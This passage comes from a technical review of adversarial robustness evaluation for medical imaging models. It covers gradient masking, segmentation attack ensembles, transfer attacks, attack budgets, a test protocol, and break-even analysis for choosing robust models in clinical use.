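| Ordinary | 97.48 ± 0.10 | 93.56 ± 2.51 | 0.44 ± 0.40 | 0.10 ± 0.17 |
| PGD | 95.31 ± 0.16 | 91.41 ± 1.78 | 83.33 ± 1.80 | 61.04 ± 4.53 |
| TRADES | 93.59 ± 0.18 | 90.49 ± 1.75 | 85.86 ± 1.11 | 67.58 ± 3.97 |

The ordinary and PGD-trained networks each lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy at the new hospital, so the PGD-trained networks' much greater robustness to attack did not reduce the loss. The TRADES networks lost slightly less, 3.1 points, but their accuracy at the new hospital was still the lowest of the three. The comparison included only one new hospital, where standard deviations were about 2 points, so it could have missed small benefits or harms.

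Alhamoud and colleagues suggested that adversarial training did little harm here because differences between hospitals resemble small pixel changes. Adversarial training did worse in their 2022 tests on four collections of everyday images. On all four, ordinary networks were more accurate than PGD-trained ones in unfamiliar settings, and their accuracy fell by fewer points between familiar and unfamiliar settings. On the hardest collection, ordinary networks were 44.1% accurate and PGD-trained networks were 27.5% accurate.

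Chest X-rays gave a similar result to the tissue images. The 2020 study with dual batch normalisation tested its networks on 22,433 X-rays from a collection not used for training, and the adversarially trained network performed about as well as the ordinary one.

A model's resistance to attacks can also weaken at a new hospital. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 22 points for the PGD-trained networks and 18 for the TRADES networks, far more than clean accuracy did. Robust accuracy may therefore be much lower at the hospital that buys the model than on the developer's own images.

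### What an attack score can stand in for

If an attack found the worst perturbation for every image, robust accuracy would be the guaranteed minimum accuracy under any degradation that stays within the budget. Sensor noise of up to 4 grey levels, for example, couldn't push accuracy below the score at 4/255. Real attacks can miss the worst case, so the measured score is an estimate of that minimum.

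Most of the degradations in these studies are much larger than the changes an attack is allowed to make. On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 57.5% under attack but only 45.8% on corrupted images, so its score under attack was not a lower bound for its score on corrupted images. Allowing larger attacks wouldn't fix this, because a perturbation big enough to include a strong contrast change could also erase the disease from the image.

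A model's score under attack is at best weak evidence of how it will perform on images that differ by more than the attack budget allows. The evidence is strongest for random noise. Adversarial training usually helps with noise, and in both of the 2018 matched pairs, the model that did better under attack also did better under noise. The medical results give no reason to expect the more attack-resistant model to do better on contrast changes or images from new hospitals. Attack scores often don't distinguish between ordinarily trained models at all, because a strong attack at a common budget reduces all their scores to about zero.

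## How the choice of attack changes the ranking

A measured robustness gap depends on how many images have an adversarial example within the budget, and on how many of those examples the attack finds. Suppose two models classify every clean image correctly. If a share $v$ of the images have an adversarial example, and the attack finds a share $s$ of them, then

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = 1 - s\,v.$$

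A weak attack has a low $s$, and $s$ can differ between the two models. Suppose $v$ is 0.6 for both, so each has a true robust accuracy of 40%. If the attack finds 50% of model A's adversarial examples and 90% of model B's, A scores 70% and B scores 46%, even though they are equally robust. A weak attack can also hide a real difference. If $v$ is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the attack finds all of A's adversarial examples but only half of B's, both models score 60%, although B's true robust accuracy is 20%.

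In 2024, Malik and colleagues found that six medical segmentation models ranked differently under FGSM, PGD and VAFA. Even the loss an attack uses can change the scores. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 defended classifiers. Under the strongest version, average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with a loss based on the difference between two logits. Replacing PGD's fixed steps with self-adjusting ones lowered the averages by at most 2 points.

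### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking can make $s$ low for one model and high for another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Five of the seven kept 5% accuracy or less. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which doesn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

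Masking has several causes, and an attacker who knows the cause can usually get around it. Some defences clean up the image with a step $g$ that has no useful derivative, then pass the result to the classifier $f$. Because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can run the image through both steps but treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Other defences alter the image at random, which makes each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences repeats a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the repetition.

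Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A gradient-free or transfer attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

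The third sign has a simple proof. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to identify robustness claims that can't be true.

The first sign appeared in Rodriguez's 2023 tests on photographs, where FGSM did more damage than PGD to the two shallowest networks. This pattern is a sign of masking only in white-box tests. In transfer tests, FGSM can do more damage than PGD for other reasons, such as that it moves nearly every pixel by the full budget and PGD often doesn't.

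*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a full set of checks on one defended classifier of small photographs. The iterative attack was stronger than the single-step one, with accuracy at 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD and 76.3% under one step. Accuracy under a transfer attack was 59.2%. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 cut accuracy from 43.7% to 10.7%, 0.5% and zero. Random search found nothing, but the team tried only 100 points per image, while Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000.

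Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a model is free of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as conclusive, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, because they often need more than 100,000 queries per image, according to Carlini and colleagues, and randomised models can defeat them.

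Gradient masking remains a concern for newer training methods. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, lists TRADES among the methods that can mask gradients at some settings. Mouton and colleagues and Alhamoud and colleagues both used TRADES on medical images and tested their networks with AutoAttack, whose gradient-free component gives some protection against mistaking masked gradients for robustness.

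A defence can also look effective because the attacker didn't know about it. In their 2026 ultrasound study, Dietrich and McShannon attacked a UNet with two query-based methods, using 500 queries per clip. The first lowered average Dice from 0.76 to 0.47, and denoising the attacked images raised it to 0.57. But the attack had targeted the network without denoising. Dietrich and McShannon consider this realistic because a hospital might add a defence without the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Their objection is persuasive here because an attacker who can query the system could run the same attack on the network with denoising.

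### SEA, an attack ensemble for segmentation

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) addresses the same problem as CosPGD does. An attack that uses the cross-entropy loss keeps working on pixels that the model already gets wrong. With two classes, a pixel's influence on the attack is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A pixel that the model gets wrong with $p = 0.1$ therefore has nine times the influence of one that it gets right with $p = 0.9$.

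Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks, each with a different loss:

1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, a pixel's influence peaks when $p$ is about 0.3. At $p = 0.01$ it is only about a seventh of that peak.
2. Masked cross-entropy, which ignores every pixel that the model currently gets wrong. The drawback is that ignored pixels can drift back to the correct answer.
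3. Balanced masked cross-entropy, which also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images.

The third loss targets IoU, averaged over classes. For class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of correctly labelled pixels, $FP_c$ the number wrongly given that label, $FN_c$ the number missed and $N_c = TP_c + FN_c$ the total. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} \le \frac{TP_c}{N_c}.$$

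Lowering the right-hand side forces IoU down as well. Dividing by $N_c$ gives small classes more weight. If the training images contain 100 times as many liver pixels as lesion pixels, each lesion pixel counts 100 times as much as a liver pixel.

Each attack takes 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the allowed budget, the next 90 use 1.5 times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. Each stage starts from the previous result, cut back to the new limit, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck. For pixel accuracy, SEA then keeps the most damaging of the three attacks' results for each image.

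Two adversarially trained models in the 2023 results, a CNN (UPerNet with a ConvNeXt encoder) and a transformer (Segmenter), have similar pixel accuracy on clean images of everyday scenes. The table gives their pixel accuracy in percent under SEA, CosPGD and SegPGD, an earlier version of PGD for segmentation.

| Budget | Attack | CNN | Transformer | Transformer's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
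| 0 | None | 70.5 | 69.1 | −1.4 |
| 4/255 | CosPGD | 57.5 | 57.4 | −0.1 |
| | SegPGD | 55.9 | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| | SEA | 55.5 | 55.3 | −0.2 |
| 8/255 | CosPGD | 37.6 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| | SegPGD | 28.5 | 38.5 | 10.0 |
| | SEA | 26.4 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| 12/255 | CosPGD | 19.5 | 25.6 | 6.1 |
| | SegPGD | 5.5 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| | SEA | 3.1 | 8.9 | 5.8 |

At 8/255 the transformer leads the CNN under every attack, but its lead ranges from 4 to 10 points. SegPGD exaggerates the gap because it is almost as strong as SEA against the CNN but much weaker than SEA against the transformer. At 4/255 the transformer leads under SegPGD, but the two models are level under SEA.

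Across all the models in the 2023 study, SEA lowered pixel accuracy by up to 28.5 points more than CosPGD and up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD. Some models with similar clean accuracy still differed widely under SEA. The pixel accuracy of one adversarially trained model fell from 92.7% on clean data to 71.7% at 8/255, while that of its ordinary counterpart fell from 93.4% to 4.9% at only 1/255.

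SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. SEA uses 900 steps, though, which still makes it far more thorough than the tests in the main 3D medical comparisons, which used 5 (Daza and colleagues) or 20 (Malik and colleagues).

### Ten attacks and the loss of small objects

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255, including some that use SEA's losses, and kept the most damaging result. Their 22 adversarially trained models segment street scenes or everyday photographs rather than medical images.

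Earlier researchers had trained several of these models on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The models did almost as well as ordinary ones on clean images and seemed robust, but under the ten attacks, none kept more than about half a percent of pixel accuracy. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded in 2023 that one of these training methods, DDC-AT, only masks gradients.

Another method of this kind, SegPGD-AT, had a reported mean IoU of 17.0% at 8/255. In the 2024 test, a corresponding network scored 0.02%. Halmosi and colleagues had to train that network themselves because the original weights weren't public, and its clean score was also lower than the original's.

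The table shows four of their 2024 street-scene models, which share an architecture. Scores are IoU in percent, averaged over images. The last two models were trained only on adversarial images, one with PGD and one with SegPGD.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD only | SegPGD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.5 | 45.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
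| Adam-based, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon loss | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

The first two models form a pair with clean scores 1.6 points apart. DAG, the attack that Paschali and colleagues used on brain MRI in 2018, gives DDC-AT a lead of 40 points. The full set of attacks reduces both models to zero, so that gap is false. (Paschali and colleagues computed their perturbations on surrogates, so masking in the tested networks couldn't have misled DAG in the same way.)

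The last two models show the opposite error. Their clean scores are 0.7 points apart, and there is no meaningful gap between them under DAG or ALMAProx, but the SegPGD model is 6 points better under the worst of the ten attacks. No single attack was strongest against all four models, so choosing one in advance would have favoured some of them.

The same study found that small objects disappear first. In one example, the attacks deleted small birds from the predicted masks but left much of a large bird intact. In 2024 tests on the smaller of two models that Croce and colleagues had trained, the attacks reduced accuracy on foreground pixels from 86.4% to 53.0% and foreground IoU averaged over images from 42.3% to 7.3%. The usual scores don't reflect most of this damage, because a few large objects account for most of the pixels.

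Suppose one scan has a lesion of 10,000 pixels, and the model finds 9,000 of them. In a second scan, the model misses a 100-pixel lesion entirely. Neither scan has false positives. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 9,000/10,100, or 0.89, while averaging the two scans' IoUs gives (0.90 + 0)/2, or 0.45.

Medical studies usually average Dice over scans, which avoids this problem, but a small lesion still has little effect on the score when it shares a scan with a large one. If both lesions were in the same scan, a model that outlined the large one perfectly and missed the small one would score 0.995. An attack could therefore make a model miss an early metastasis and barely change its Dice score. A comparison of models for finding small lesions should report how many lesions each model still detects under attack, grouped by size.

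The evidence on small objects comes from photographs, and none of the medical comparisons above measured the effect directly. Daza and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training helped most with large structures, which is consistent with that evidence.

### Transfer attacks and shared training

A transfer attack avoids masking in the target because it uses only the surrogate's gradients, but its result depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), using 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. They trained two CNNs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, from either ImageNet weights (pretrained) or random weights.

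The attack budget was chosen by eye as the largest that still looked subtle on every kind of image, which was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same perturbation with its values randomly rearranged barely changed AUROC, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise rather than the amount.

The 2020 results below are AUROCs when surrogate and target share an architecture, averaged over both architectures and over FGSM and PGD.

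| Images | Surrogate | Pretrained target | Randomly initialised target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | None (clean) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| | Random | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-ray | None (clean) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | Pretrained | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lymph node | None (clean) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Pretrained | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | Random | 0.71 | 0.41 |

On retinal photographs and X-rays, the pretrained target looks less robust than the other target if the surrogate is pretrained, and more robust if the surrogate is randomly initialised. The lymph node models have the same clean AUROC to two decimals, but the gap between them under attack is 0.01 with one surrogate and 0.30 with the other.

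Pretraining also helped attacks transfer between architectures. In a 2020 test on retinal photographs, attacks made with a pretrained surrogate of the other architecture lowered a pretrained target's AUROC to 0.24, compared with 0.55 when neither network was pretrained. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of the same features from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. The effect was largest for retinal photographs, where pretraining also improved clean performance most.

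Sharing training data has a similar effect. In a 2020 experiment on randomly initialised networks with the same architecture, attacks made with a surrogate trained on the target's own lymph node images cut the target's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.41. When the surrogate was trained on an equally large set of other images from the same collection, AUROC fell only to 0.67. A developer who keeps training data private therefore has some protection against outsiders.

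Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers use fewer standard components and disclose less about a system's design. Carlini and colleagues instead follow a long-standing rule in computer security that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Bortsova and colleagues want a realistic estimate for an attacker with limited knowledge, while Carlini and colleagues want to know the worst that any attacker could do. The second approach is safer for ranking two models, because results from the first depend on both each model's robustness and its resemblance to the surrogate.

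### A large comparison of networks without medical training

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), is much larger. It covers four medical datasets, seven attacks, five budgets and 25 pairs of surrogate and target models, for a total of 3,500 configurations. Attacks succeeded more often against ViTs than against CNNs.

This ranking is weak evidence about medical models. The team used networks with ImageNet weights and didn't fine-tune them on the medical images, so the networks never learned to tell one tissue or disease from another. The paper gives no clean accuracies, and it defines attack success as the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong. By that definition, a network that guesses evenly among the nine tissue classes of PathMNIST would have an attack success rate of 89% even with no attack.

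The results fit this explanation. When the budget rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, success rates rose by less than 4 points. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success depends little on the size of the perturbation, but it is more likely that many of the answers were wrong from the start, or that the smallest budget was already enough. The attacks had some effect on the CNNs, since white-box attacks succeeded about 94% of the time.

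One of the seven attacks also seems to be mislabelled. It combines gradients from all the networks in a family and is then tested on that same family, so the target is probably one of the networks used to build the attack. That would explain why the attack's "black-box" success rate (92.3%) was almost as high as its white-box rate (93.4%).

### Attack budgets on one scale

The main medical studies use very different budgets. The table converts them to the 0 to 1 scale and to grey levels out of 255.

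| Study | Budget ε | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, 2022 | 0.00025 to 0.0015, and 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.38, and 25.5 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022 | 0.0004 (skin), 0.004 (X-ray), 0.008 (OCT) | 0.1, 1 and 2 |
| Alhamoud and colleagues, 2022 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Bortsova and colleagues, 2020 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2026 | 0.016 | 4 |
| Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026 | 0.004 to 0.031 | 1 to 8 |
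| Malik and colleagues, 2024 | 0.016 and 0.031 | 4 and 8 |
| Daza and colleagues, 2021 | up to 0.063 | up to 16 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 0.078 | 20 |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 2026 | 0.008 to 0.125 | 2 to 32 |

The largest budget is about 500 times the smallest. Some entries are uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues gave no unit, so their unit is inferred. Daza and colleagues may have applied their limit after standardising the scans, which would make the largest change about 3 grey levels. Curl and colleagues rescaled their images to between −1 and 1, and if they applied the budgets afterwards, the true values are half those shown. Paschali and colleagues (2018) are missing because they didn't report ε for FGSM and DAG has no fixed limit.

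Several of these budgets are smaller than one grey level, so rounding may remove the changes when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 100.38, the file stores 100. A change of 0.6 is rounded up to a full level, so saving makes it larger. Saving an attacked 8-bit image therefore removes the attack completely if its budget is below half a level.

The outcome is different if the software resized the image before the attack, because resizing produces fractional values. If an attack raises 100 such pixels by 0.38 levels each, on average about 38 of them will round to one level higher than they would have without the attack, and the other 62 will round to the same level. The total increase is still about 38 levels, so much of the attack can survive rounding.

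CT files usually store Hounsfield units as whole numbers. With a window of 400 units, one grey level is about 1.6 units, so rounding removes changes smaller than about a third of a grey level.

These tiny changes can greatly reduce a model's accuracy while the image is still in memory. In 2023, Croce and colleagues' SEA attack lowered an ordinary model's pixel accuracy from 93.4% to 70.0% with changes of at most a quarter of a grey level. Also in 2023, Halmosi and Jelasity made a street-scene model mislabel 99.18% of one image's pixels with changes of at most 0.28 levels. These results show how close a model is to failing, but a real attacker would need access to the loaded image or a file format with finer steps.

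### A test protocol

A fair comparison of two models could follow these steps, which draw partly on recommendations by Carlini and colleagues. They warn against following any checklist mechanically, because an ineffective defence could pass every item.

1. Match the models. Put the same effort into training both, and compare them only if their clean scores pass an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand.

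2. Fix the budgets before attacking anything. A reasonable set would be 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. State whether the limit applies before or after the software standardises the image.

3. Attack each model adaptively. Give the attacker access to the whole system, including any denoising or other preprocessing, and choose a loss that suits the task. Start from at least ten random points, and keep doubling the number of steps until the attack stops improving. Add a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack. For the transfer attack, give each target a surrogate with the same architecture and pretraining.

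4. Take the worst case for each image. Suppose attacks X and Y each leave a model with 50 correct answers out of 100. If the same 50 images survive both attacks, robust accuracy is 50%. If X and Y spare different images, it is zero. Two models can therefore have identical scores under every single attack and still differ by 50 points. For segmentation, take the lowest Dice score for each scan, and count the lesions that the model still finds.

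5. Plot the whole curve of accuracy against budget, up to the point where accuracy reaches zero. A binary search saves computation. For each image, try 8 grey levels, then 4 or 12 depending on the result, and so on. Six attacks locate the breaking point between 0 and 16 levels to within a quarter of a level, and sorting the breaking points gives the curve.

6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and run the full set of attacks on every copy. Five seeds per architecture is a sensible minimum for comparing architectures. Someone choosing between two finished models can skip this step.

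7. Report intervals for the gap at each budget. With 500 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives each model's score a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. Resampling patients, rather than images, accounts for patients who contributed several images. Dietrich and McShannon show how wide the interval can be on a small test set. Their first attack lowered Dice by 0.29 on average over 31 thyroid nodules, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.36.

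## Choosing a model for clinical use

If two models have the same clean accuracy and nothing else separates them, a hospital should choose the more robust one. To see why, suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of the images. If a model's accuracy is $C$ on clean images and $R$ on attacked ones, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R.$$

If two models have the same $C$, their overall accuracy differs by $q$ times the robustness gap. This difference is zero if nobody attacks and favours the more robust model if anybody does. The hospital can therefore choose the more robust model without knowing how common attacks are.

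Choosing the more robust of two models that score the same on clean data is sound under two conditions, which real pairs of models seldom meet. The robustness gap has to hold for the attacks the hospital will face, because a different attack can reverse the ranking. The models must also be equal in every other way that matters to patients.

### Differences that a matched score can hide

Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and two models each make 50 mistakes. One misses 10 cancers and raises 40 false alarms, while the other misses 40 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate, but a screening programme would probably want the first, even if the second resisted attacks better.

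Models with the same average accuracy can also differ in accuracy on particular groups of patients. Suppose a test set has 800 images from an old scanner and 200 from a new one. Model A is right on 92% of the old scanner's images and 82% of the new one's, and model B is right on 90% of both. Each gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, but at a hospital that has only the new scanner, A would be 8 percentage points less accurate than B.

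The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns device makers about this problem. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment.

Calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, is easier to fix. If a model assigns a 90% chance of disease to 1,000 patients and 900 of them have it, the model is well calibrated for that group. Tripling its logits would raise the predicted chance to 99.86%, implying one or two healthy patients in the group instead of 100, but would not change its answers or its robustness. A developer can often correct such miscalibration by dividing the logits by a constant, so poor calibration alone is a weak reason to reject the more robust model.

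Speed may be harder to fix. Averaging five networks takes about five times the computation of one, which could matter for urgent scans.

Robustness matters most where software acts without a doctor's review, because a doctor who reads every image may notice when an attack has changed the model's answer. In Foote and colleagues' 2021 study, the attacks fooled the network but not the pathologist. For devices that help doctors read images, FDA describes the usual main test as a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

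### When the more robust model is less accurate

Suppose the more robust model is 1 point less accurate on clean images and 40 points more accurate under attack. It gains $40q$ points from the attacked images and loses $1-q$ points on the rest, so it is better overall only if

$$40q > 1 - q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{41}.$$

The more robust model would score higher overall only if attackers altered more than 1 image in 41 (about 2.4%), or about 1,220 images a year at a hospital with 50,000. In general, a model that loses $c$ points on clean images and gains $g$ points under attack breaks even when attackers alter a fraction $q = c/(c+g)$ of the images. For the hospital with only the new scanner, an 8-point loss and a 40-point gain would put the threshold at 1 in 6.

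The table applies this to published comparisons of ordinary and adversarial training. It treats Dice like accuracy, as an average over images.

| Comparison | Clean cost in points | Gain under attack in points | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhamoud and colleagues, 2022, tissue images, PGD training (accuracy) | 2.2 | 82.9 | 1 in 39 |
| Alhamoud and colleagues, 2022, tissue images, TRADES (accuracy) | 3.9 | 85.4 | 1 in 23 |
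| Li and colleagues, 2020, pancreas CT (Dice) | 8.8 | 64.0 | 1 in 8 |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2026, PathMNIST (balanced accuracy) | 12.5 | about 57.5 | 1 in 6 |

Sometimes a model can be made more robust without losing accuracy on clean images. Ma and Liang's adaptive training in 2022 raised Dice scores on both clean and attacked hippocampus images, so it would have improved results at any attack rate.

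These gains were measured under white-box attacks. Against a weaker attacker, the ordinary model would keep more of its accuracy, so the robust model's advantage would be smaller. If the 40-point gain fell to 10, the threshold would rise from 1 in 41 to 1 in 11.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls from 1 in 41 to 1 in 401. If it does a tenth as much harm, for example because it leads to an unjustified payment rather than a missed cancer, the threshold rises to 1 in 5.

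Having doctors review the model's output can also raise the threshold. Suppose doctors catch half of a model's ordinary errors, which tend to occur on difficult images, and 90% of the errors that attacks cause on easy ones. The 1-point loss then shrinks to 0.5 points and the 40-point gain to 4, so the threshold becomes 1 in 9.

### Adversarial training and its alternatives

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues called the trade-off an "ethical conundrum" because protection against attackers may lead to wrong diagnoses for other patients. Later studies have looked for protection that leads to fewer of these errors.

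One option is a second network that detects attacked images. Joel, Avesta and colleagues compared detection with adversarial training on networks that classify lesions as malignant or not (*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, 2023). The table below gives their results as percent accuracy. The last four columns are for test sets that were half clean and half attacked.

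| Images | Original network, clean | No defence | Adversarial training | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4 | 50.6 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Mammograms | 76.4 | 50.2 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| Brain MRI | 92.4 | 50.0 | 87.9 | 74.1 | 80.0 |

A detector leaves the diagnostic network unchanged, so it does harm on clean images only when it rejects one by mistake. On CT and mammograms, accuracy with the detector almost equalled the original clean accuracy, which suggests that it caught nearly every attacked image and rejected few clean ones. It did much worse on MRI. A doctor still has to read the rejected images, and the detector wasn't tested against an attacker who tried to fool both it and the diagnostic network.

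These test sets correspond to $q = 0.5$, an attack rate far above every threshold in the earlier table. Joel and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on clean images alone, so we can't tell from their results which defence would be better at a low attack rate.

The scores without a defence are also too high. In separate tests, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD added up to almost exactly 100% for all three kinds of image. This would happen if the attack reversed every answer, including the network's mistakes, which would become correct. Robust accuracy as usually defined would then be close to zero, and the mixed scores would be 38% to 46% instead of about 50%.

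*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rates how visible small objects are in CT scans of a plastic test object, to help hospitals choose radiation doses. Adversarial training cut the success rate of an iterative attack on these ratings from about 50% to 7%, and the researchers reported no loss of performance.

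But that attack was probably too weak. It had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it should have succeeded on nearly every image before the training. A one-step attack had done better, at 75%, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The trained network may be less robust than the 7% suggests.

RobMedNAS looks for robust designs instead of changing the training. Its task is image synthesis, so its results may not carry over to diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues searched a space of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ possible UNet designs in two ways. One search tried 200 designs at random, and the other used earlier results to pick the next design. They ran each search 15 times. The table gives the 2024 Dice scores for bone, with the most robust design from each kind of search.

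| Network | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted UNet, ordinary training | 0.786 | 0.539 |
| Handcrafted UNet, adversarial training | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| Best design from random search | 0.801 | 0.678 |
| Best design from guided search | 0.782 | 0.712 |

On bone, the random search's design has the highest average score until attackers alter about 29% of images, and the adversarially trained UNet has the highest above that. The paper favours the guided search, but that search's design isn't the best on bone at any attack rate. On soft tissue, it beat the adversarially trained UNet on both clean and attacked images. These comparisons rely on a one-step attack, and a stronger one could change the order.

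Zhang and colleagues' 15 guided searches processed roughly 22 million training slices, compared with at most about 3.4 million for adversarially training the handcrafted UNet, if each attacked slice counts twice. They present the search partly as a way to avoid the computation that adversarial training requires, but it would save computation only if other teams could reuse the design.

### Who might attack, and why

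Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that people have unusually strong reasons to attack image models in American medicine. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided.

They described several hypothetical attacks:

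- An insurer requires a melanoma classifier to confirm that a mole needs removing. A dishonest dermatologist adds noise to photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer pays for unnecessary surgery.
- A drug company alters the scans in a clinical trial so that software measures smaller tumours.
- An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever software confirms a diagnosis alters mildly positive images to avoid the expense.
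- An eye doctor sticks a small printed pattern on the camera lens, and the software labels every patient as diseased.

To show that such attacks could work, they trained three ResNet-50 classifiers and attacked them with PGD at ε = 0.02 and with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that work on any image. For the transfer attacks, they used a separately trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The 2018 results are accuracies in percent.

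| Images | Clean | PGD, white-box | PGD, transfer | Adversarial patch, transfer | Patch cut from a real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 78.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9 | 0 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 92.1 |
| Skin | 87.6 | 0 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 67.5 |

A patch on the lens would affect every image from that camera, so it would reach the break-even threshold of 1 image in 41 if it stayed in place for nine days a year. Ordinary fraud would have to be very common to do the same. The $272 billion estimate is about 8% of 2016 spending. Even if 8% of images came from fraudulent claims, fraudsters would have to alter nearly a third of those images to reach the threshold.

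Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, put more emphasis on billing codes. They cited advice on the Endocrine Society's website that, for patients with obesity, doctors should bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers are likely to reject a claim that combines it with obesity. Every code is true, but the doctor has chosen them so that the insurer's software will approve the claim.

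### Whether attackers would bother with pixels

Adversarial robustness matters less when the attacker works inside the hospital and can change both the image and the result, because they may have easier ways to cheat, such as editing the report or sending in another patient's scan. It matters more when an insurer runs the model. The dermatologist in the first example supplies the photograph but can't change the insurer's software or its output.

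An insurer could detect a scan swapped in from another patient. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for the same image in other claims. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass both checks. If the case is also borderline, an expert reviewer couldn't easily tell that the model's answer was wrong.

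*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019) adds the psychological argument that many doctors who would never send a fake image might rotate a real one, or send the most favourable of several photographs. Finlayson counts both as adversarial attacks.

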